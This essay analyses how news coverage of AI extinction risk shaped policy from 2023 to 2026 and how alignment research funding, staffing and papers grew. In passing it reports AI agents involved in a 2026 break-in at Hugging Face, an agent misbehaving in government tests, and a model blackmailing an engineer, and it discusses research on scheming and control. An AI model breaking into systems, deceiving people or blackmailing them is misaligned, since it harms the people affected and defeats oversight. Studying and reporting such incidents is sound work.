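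Campaigners reached the senators without relying on the press, and the hearing record includes a memorandum that the Future of Life Institute wrote the day before. Companies also saw an opportunity. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the senators that a "period of focused public attention" was precisely the time to set rules, and recommended regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

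Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system that September, but Congress did not enact it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed sessions with executives, researchers and campaigners. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. In the terms that Signé reviews, public attention had opened an agenda window in Congress, but no decision window followed.

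### The executive order of October 2023

Biden could direct federal agencies by executive order without Congress. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October, opens by listing dangers including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. Many of its provisions concern present harms. For example, The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) describes a plan for the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, so that Americans could tell whether a message from the government was real.

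The order also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023) reported that this requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any company had used at the time. The government could not use this provision to stop a release.

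The order covers part of the alignment problem, though it does not mention extinction. Its definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade "human control or oversight" through deception, as well as models that could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Someone familiar with the arguments about loss of control evidently influenced the drafting, but they may not have learned those arguments from the news.

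Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2023) that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and learning how software could clone a voice. The Cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings, and so had the president's council of science advisers.

Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI. Fortune (2023) reported in a separate article that the film had helped inspire the order. Reed made the weaker claim that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned", the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. The film reached cinemas in July, after officials had told Diamond in June that executive orders were on the way.

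Barack Obama was another influence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023), he noticed the advances in AI in 2022 and raised them with Biden, who asked him to help the administration develop its policy. Coverage may have added to the pressure for an order, but Biden had his own experience of the technology and advisers already interested in it.

### Britain and the Bletchley summit

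The British case is better evidence that warnings about extinction influenced a government, because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted one. His government at first had other priorities. In mid-March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter, it announced a taskforce whose main purpose was to help Britain build and use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A policy paper it published the day after the letter proposed no new regulator and mentioned existential risk only in passing.

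On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in Downing Street. According to the official summary, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". All three executives signed the extinction statement, which came out six days later. Sunak then said people would be concerned by reports that AI posed existential risks, and assured them that the government was looking at the matter carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

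Sunak's remark shows that he had noticed the coverage and felt he should respond to it. But he had already discussed the danger with three of the signatories, so the coverage probably helped him justify the summit more than it informed him of the argument for it. He also had other reasons to want a summit. DeepMind is based in London, Britain was looking for an international role after leaving the European Union, and Sunak wanted the country to be the home of AI safety regulation.

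A newspaper article may have influenced the choice of chair for the British government's AI taskforce. In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth argued in the Financial Times for slowing down "the race to God-like AI". In June the government made him chair of the taskforce, which then concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. Ministers almost certainly knew his views, but he had also co-written a well-known annual report on AI since 2018, so he might have got the job without the article.

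In a speech on 26 October, Sunak read out most of the 22-word statement and announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models. He said that humanity might, in the most extreme cases, lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. He also said he would not rush to regulate.

At Bletchley Park the following week, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risk. The signatories warned of potentially "catastrophic" harm and of unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration had no legal force, and the companies' agreement to let governments test their models was voluntary. The new institute was more substantial because it took over the taskforce's staff and initial £100 million.

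### ChatGPT, lobbyists and fellows

ChatGPT's popularity is enough to explain why both governments took up AI in early 2023, but not why they became interested in the risk of losing control of it. Using a chatbot for everyday tasks gives people little reason to fear that. The governments must have got the idea from someone, but researchers, executives or officials' own advisers could have supplied it without help from journalists.

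Technology companies had access to government. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. That figure covers every subject they lobbied on, and nearly all of the money was spent before ChatGPT's release. Lobbying helps explain the form of the government's response more than its timing. Companies got voluntary pledges and a duty to report, which required little of them. But they did not simply get what they asked for, since Altman had asked for licences.

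Lazzaro also summarises an October 2023 Politico investigation into fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The foundation paid more than a dozen fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. A fellow in Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal, but critics feared that the fellows would divert Congress from present harms and from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

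The fellows were well placed to influence what senators read and whom they met, but there is less evidence that they influenced the outcome. Blumenthal spent much of his opening speech on present harms, although his fellow may have arrived after the hearing. The plan Schumer's group published was largely about investment. If the fellows were trying to get these senators to prioritize extinction risk, they had limited success.

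People with similar connections had been working in government before the coverage began. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, who served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff. According to the article, he and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff ultimately pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The administration also limited exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so it did not need frightening news stories to act on advanced AI.

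After ChatGPT's release, campaigners used news coverage to support their lobbying. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes several groups that had appeared within months of each other, most of them linked to effective altruism. One, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, launched in August 2023. By October it said it had met two dozen lawmakers, and outlets including Axios and Vox had reported on its research and polling. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

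Coverage and lobbying are only partly rival explanations, because some of both came from the same groups. A senator could read about one of those polls and then meet the people who had commissioned it. The groups had proposals and paid staff, and the publicity around ChatGPT gave them a better chance of getting a meeting.

### Why official interest fell in 2024 and 2025

Official interest in existential risk fell much more sharply than general public concern about AI. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, the safety bill that both houses of the state legislature had passed and that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and might give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He was willing to regulate AI, having signed 17 other bills on it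 in the previous month, including several on deepfakes. But companies had fought SB 1047 harder, and the disasters it aimed to prevent had not happened.

The 2024 election changed US policy on AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended developers' duty to report safety tests, which had lasted less than 15 months. On 23 January, Trump ordered officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

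The Paris summit of February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley, but the French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Britain said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

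AI headlines were still plentiful and general concern had hardly fallen, so if either had determined what governments did, the Paris summit should have been more like Bletchley. The dip in concern about extinction in late 2024 may have contributed to the shift, but the change of US president, competition with China and two years without the predicted disaster are at least as plausible as causes.

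Most of the new government action on existential risk came in the seven months between the pause letter and the Bletchley summit. That period is a rough guide to how long the first wave of coverage was useful to people who wanted governments to act. Later developments largely built on institutions that already existed. The British institute kept its staff and work through a change of governing party and a change of name. Bengio's international report on AI safety, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out just before the Paris summit. Biden's order was easier to undo because his successor could cancel it with a signature.

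California continued to legislate, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the milder bill that Anthropic had endorsed. The law was binding, unlike the 2023 pledges, which received far more coverage.

### From the break-in to the White House accord

The Trump administration was already taking more interest in the most capable models before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an executive order from early June 2026 that created a category of "covered frontier models" and expanded national security oversight of them. The oversight was voluntary, and companies did not need a licence or permission to release a model. Some of the order's tasks resembled those in the earlier order that Trump had revoked.

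The dates that followed help to separate the effects of the incidents from those of the warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclose the break-in | Incident report |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish details | Incident report |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence | Proposed law |
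| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Public warning |
| 23 September | Sanders and Greg Casar present the full bill | Proposed law |
| 29 September | Trump and six executives sign an accord | Voluntary pledge |
| 3 November | Midterm elections | Election |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham calls for an international compact | Proposal |

Sanders announced his bill five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have prompted it. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that his announcement began with lines the OpenAI agents had written about finding the message board. He also cited the July letter from employees of AI companies. In MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), his office cites incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as reasons for the bill.

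Sanders therefore relied mainly on real events, but how the public learned of them may have mattered too. He announced the bill six weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility and eight days after the detailed reports, which gave him dialogue to quote. The timing could also reflect the Senate's summer break. Sanders also cited the news, saying that "nearly every day, there is a frightening new story" about companies losing control of their technology. But NDTV described him as "again" calling for a pause, so neither the reports nor the stories had given him the idea.

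The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Penalties would include prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, according to the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In his statement, Casar warns of "rogue AI", the term reporters had made common in July.

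The ban would be hard to apply. According to MeriTalk, the bill's summary defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A court might have to decide whether the ban covered a product already on sale.

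The resignation and Amodei's essay may have helped the bill gain attention and supporters by the time the sponsors presented it in full. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but says the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It also reports that Trump was still resisting calls for more oversight.

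Six days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the results. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

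Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a sentence that leaves open turning the measures into law "over time". Trump also told the audience that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", which is an argument for going faster. The only immediately binding change was his order that day for federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

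The accord's contents suggest that the incidents influenced it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it followed a series of incident disclosures. One clause, which would have looked odd in 2023, commits companies to controls that stop their models from gaining access to other systems in unintended ways. The plan for outside evaluators resembles what Amodei had promised earlier in September, so the companies probably influenced the text as well.

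Coverage of Coxon's resignation is a plausible reason for the timing, since Trump went from resisting oversight to signing a pledge within three weeks of it. But the midterm elections were five weeks away, and the executives had their own reasons to want a promise that applied to their competitors. A voluntary accord let Trump respond to public worry without accepting the regulation he opposed.

### The midterms and the Manchester Compact

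Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale found that AI had become a prominent campaign issue for candidates of both parties, who talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. Two months after Coxon's posts reached an enormous audience, candidates were still campaigning mostly on present harms like these.

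Transformer, the Tarbell Center's newsletter, was similarly cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judging that AI had probably decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. But it found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well, while those backed by the industry had done badly. Transformer's main funder also supports AI safety organisations, so it has an interest in that comparison, but the groups' election results are fairly easy to check.

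WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. If Congress passes a law, the September coverage will be only one possible cause, along with the break-ins, electricity prices and the election result.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. His main reason was that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, a concern that Amodei and Coxon had publicised in September.

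Burnham did not have to rely on their warnings, because the AI Security Institute, which Sunak founded in 2023, had seen the Mythos agent misbehave in its own tests that summer. The 2023 coverage may therefore have had a delayed effect by helping to create an institute that could later inform another prime minister directly.

The compact is still a proposal. A parliamentary committee asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles first.

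## Attention, money and people in alignment research

Alignment research has grown faster since ChatGPT's release than before, and faster than AI research as a whole. News coverage may have contributed to this growth. Language models good enough to experiment on also contributed, as did the fortunes people made from AI companies.

Growth is hard to measure because nobody seems to have counted alignment research separately over a long period. The available figures are for AI safety, which each source defines differently.

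### Papers

The most useful count covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract to identify work on misalignment and other dangers of advanced AI, with separate classes for fairness and ordinary reliability.

| Year | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
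|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.33% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.71% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.66% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 0.96% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.53% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.15% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.07% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.34% |

Comparing shares instead of numbers of papers allows for the general growth of AI research. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so 2022 divides the series into two periods of three years. The average yearly growth factor is the cube root of the last share divided by the first:

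2019 to 2022: (0.960 ÷ 0.333)^(1/3) = 1.42

2022 to 2025: (6.07 ÷ 0.960)^(1/3) = 1.85

Safety's share therefore grew by about 42 percent a year before ChatGPT and 85 percent a year afterwards. The earlier rate is uncertain because it starts from only nine papers, but starting from 2020 instead lowers it to 16 percent and makes the acceleration look sharper.

The share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024. Two of the three 2023 conferences had deadlines before the pause letter, whereas researchers submitted all the 2024 papers after the extinction statement. If the coverage of spring 2023 brought people into the field, their first papers should have appeared in 2024. But GPT-4 and Meta's first Llama models also came out that spring and gave researchers much better systems to study, which would have raised the share at the same time.

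The papers' subjects fit the second explanation better. Nearly three-quarters are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training, or ways of attacking models and making them resist attack. Only 34 of the 2,328 safety papers are mainly about scheming and deception, and nine are mainly about control, which means keeping an AI from doing damage even if it is trying to. People frightened by the headlines would presumably be drawn to those two subjects. However, much of that work appears in blog posts and company reports, which the count leaves out.

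Most of the growth also came from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a known link to such an organisation or to one of its funders. In 2026, the figure was 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, uses a much broader count and estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number rose by 312 percent over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023, but safety was still only about 2 percent of AI research.

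ETO's later figures, in *AI safety*, show that research in the field grew by 66 percent in the United States, 119 percent in Britain and 365 percent in China between 2019 and 2024. This pattern would be strange if news coverage were the main cause, because Piper and Pearman found that North American articles about AI were much more cautionary than Chinese ones. But the United States started with a larger field, and Chinese AI research was growing in general.

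### Staff, applicants and searches

The number of people working at AI safety organisations nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, from about 400 to 1,100, according to estimates by a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people in policy and advocacy grew from 100 to 500.

In 2022 the same contributor had fitted a trend to the technical figures, which projected 484 people by 2025. The later count was 620, or 28 percent more. If the old trend would otherwise have continued, coverage, better models and new funding together added about 136 people. That may be an overestimate, because the first count probably missed some organisations. The staff numbers are also rough guesses from websites. A researcher at one Berkeley centre said it had about 18 technical staff, but the list gave 10.

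Public attention is a more plausible cause of the growth in policy work. Of the 489 policy staff on the 2025 list, 195 worked at organisations listed as founded in 2023 or later. The British and American government institutes and the European Union's AI Office employed 85 of those 195. No comparable series appears to exist for the institutes' budgets, and there is no earlier trend because the first institute opened in 2023.

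Applications to training programmes should respond to news faster than staff numbers do. One of the best-known programmes is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort (summer 2024), 1,454 for the eighth (summer 2025) and 2,210 for the tenth (summer 2026). The winter cohorts in between drew 878 and 1,296.

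These figures start too late to cover spring 2023 and end too early to cover September 2026. Applications for even the cohort that began that month were due by 7 June, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. But applications had certainly multiplied since 2022. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by one of MATS's leaders, and the discussion below it report that MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, while the number of places grew.

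Some recruiters expect the 2026 incidents to attract applicants. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* describes the attack on Hugging Face before it mentions the £10,000 stipend. Comparing the fellowship's applications with those of earlier years would help show whether describing the attack attracted applicants.

Google searches do not follow the coverage closely. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* describes steady growth in searches for "AI safety", apart from a sudden rise that began on 5 June 2025 and ended abruptly on 2 August. Nobody in the discussion could explain it. One suggestion was a European Union consultation on AI rules, but that opened a day after the rise began and lasted only about six weeks. The abrupt start and end may reflect a change in Google's data rather than in public interest.

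The 2023 forum analysis of whether attention to extinction risk crowds out attention to present harms also included searches for safety researchers. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark but slightly fewer for Paul Christiano, who is known mainly for technical alignment work. By late 2023, interest in existential risk and its best-known advocates had fallen back. No published analysis seems to cover searches for "AI alignment" in both spring 2023 and September 2026.

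### Grants

Philanthropists funded alignment research well before ChatGPT's release. The first three figures below come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, and the others from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Estimated total spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruist funders |
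| 2022 | $73 million | Open Philanthropy only |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy): technical safety, security and building up the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | As for 2024 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | As for 2024 |

The definitions differ too much to allow a precise growth rate, but funding seems to have increased about fourfold between 2017 and 2019, when AI risk got far less attention than it does now.

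The collapse of another funder makes the effect of the 2023 coverage harder to see. A charitable fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Any new donors the headlines attracted in 2023 would at first have been replacing that money.

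The timing is clearer for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, after the Hugging Face break-in and before Coxon's resignation. That was slightly more than in all of 2025. The foundation can now act quickly, and it approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first discussing it. But it already expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants that year when it published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* in May, so the increase was not a response to the break-in either.

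The head of the programme gives two main reasons for the increase. The first is that very powerful AI may arrive sooner than expected, judging by what models can do, how fast AI companies' revenue is growing and her own use of the technology. The second is that new donors may soon enter the field, and organisations need time to prepare. She does not give news coverage as a reason, though a funder may not notice everything that influences it.

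Other funders expected similar growth. The figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, compiled before the September warnings, add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. One new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, with an estimated $250 million. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the company's success.

More money of this kind may be coming. Coefficient Giving's chief executive projects that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' value. The AI boom both funds alignment research and makes AI frightening enough to report on, so funding and coverage could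 rise together even if neither affected the other.

Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, the same year it published its first open letter. The timing makes publicity a more plausible cause here, but Musk had signed the letter and was already warning about AI, so he probably didn't need news coverage to persuade him.

Companies' own spending on alignment is harder to trace. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* used guesses about the size of safety teams to estimate spending at four companies in 2023 at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. There seems to be no consistent series of estimates for later years.

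Some of the money that followed public attention went into politics, where it may lead to safety laws but doesn't fund alignment research. Three weeks before the midterms, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that campaign groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of election funding. Their main opponent, which had launched with more than $100 million, reported no new donations in the latest quarter.

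### Why researchers joined

No representative survey seems to have asked alignment researchers what brought them into the field. The closest baseline is a set of interviews with 97 AI researchers, conducted in February and March 2022 according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* reports that 13 of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment were potentially interested. The interviewer did not ask everyone this question and had just presented arguments about the risks, so the proportion among all AI researchers was probably lower, but some were evidently open to working on alignment before AI risk made headlines.

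Individual accounts mention other influences. BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories* reports that Ryan Kidd, who helped build MATS, discovered effective altruism during his doctorate. After Coxon's resignation, the engineer Robert O'Callahan left a Google team designing faster AI chips, saying that AI was already progressing too fast. The timing suggests that the public warnings may have encouraged him, but he did not mention them in the statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Leaving AI development is also different from joining alignment research.

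*Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who has argued about AI risk for 12 years, says machine-learning researchers took up alignment because improvements in language models had made it a practical problem. This explanation does not involve the news. The machine-learning researchers were curious about the older work on existential risk, but most did not engage seriously with it. The memoir adds that it became hard to separate safety research from research on making models more capable.

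Companies have a commercial reason to pay for work in that overlap, because a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults its users is a bad product. Even a company that doubted every warning about extinction would hire people to train its chatbot better. Job titles and paper counts can't be used to distinguish those people from researchers who fear losing control of a superintelligent machine.

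### What growth may have cost the field

One complaint is that "safety" now covers almost anything. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* defines AI safety as research to "identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems", which is fairly close to alignment. ETO says there is no single authoritative definition and tries to include everything in the area. A table of AI safety funders includes the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million estimate, though the programme behind it also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

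Some organizations have also changed their names. MATS once stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, and now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. A broader label can attract more allies, but it makes it easier to report growth in "safety" when alignment work has not grown.

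Some also worry that newcomers dilute the field. An influential 2022 memo opposed building a mass movement for this reason, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*. The post argues that this caution was a mistake, since AI companies kept doubling or tripling in size every year. It also argues that funders and training programmes could keep their standards high even if many weak candidates applied.

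A critic replied that rejected applicants learn to game the selection, and that half of recent MATS participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. The author disagreed, citing the falling acceptance rate and higher ratings from mentors. The critic answered that a low acceptance rate is what one would expect if the programme had become a route to prestigious jobs, and that newer mentors might be rating skill in machine learning rather than understanding of the problem. Both may be right, because a programme can produce better engineers who think less about catastrophe. The author thinks it is good that participants now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy papers.

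Public attention could also tie AI safety to one political party. Pew found that Democrats became more worried about AI while Republicans became less so. But politicians from both parties responded to Coxon. Lichtenberg reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Cruz had earlier proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and child-safety campaigners, Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters helped defeat it.

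Some researchers also fear pressure to produce striking demonstrations, because journalists will cover a model that blackmails an engineer but not a careful negative result. Nobody appears to have measured this pressure. The conference papers show little sign of it, since only five of the 2,328 are mainly about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Companies' safety reports are more likely to show it, because companies choose which tests to publicise.

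People who welcome the attention reply that obscurity was worse. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applicants when he advised an AI safety fund in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were more good applicants than the fund could support. Nate Soares used to fight for lawmakers' attention in Washington. After Coxon's resignation, he arrived to meet one representative and about six representatives came by, asking how much time was left and what they should do.

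Alignment research still has trouble turning interest into work. BlueDot Impact says in *Technical AI Safety* that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to carry them out, and that its own shortage of staff is the main limit on what it can do.
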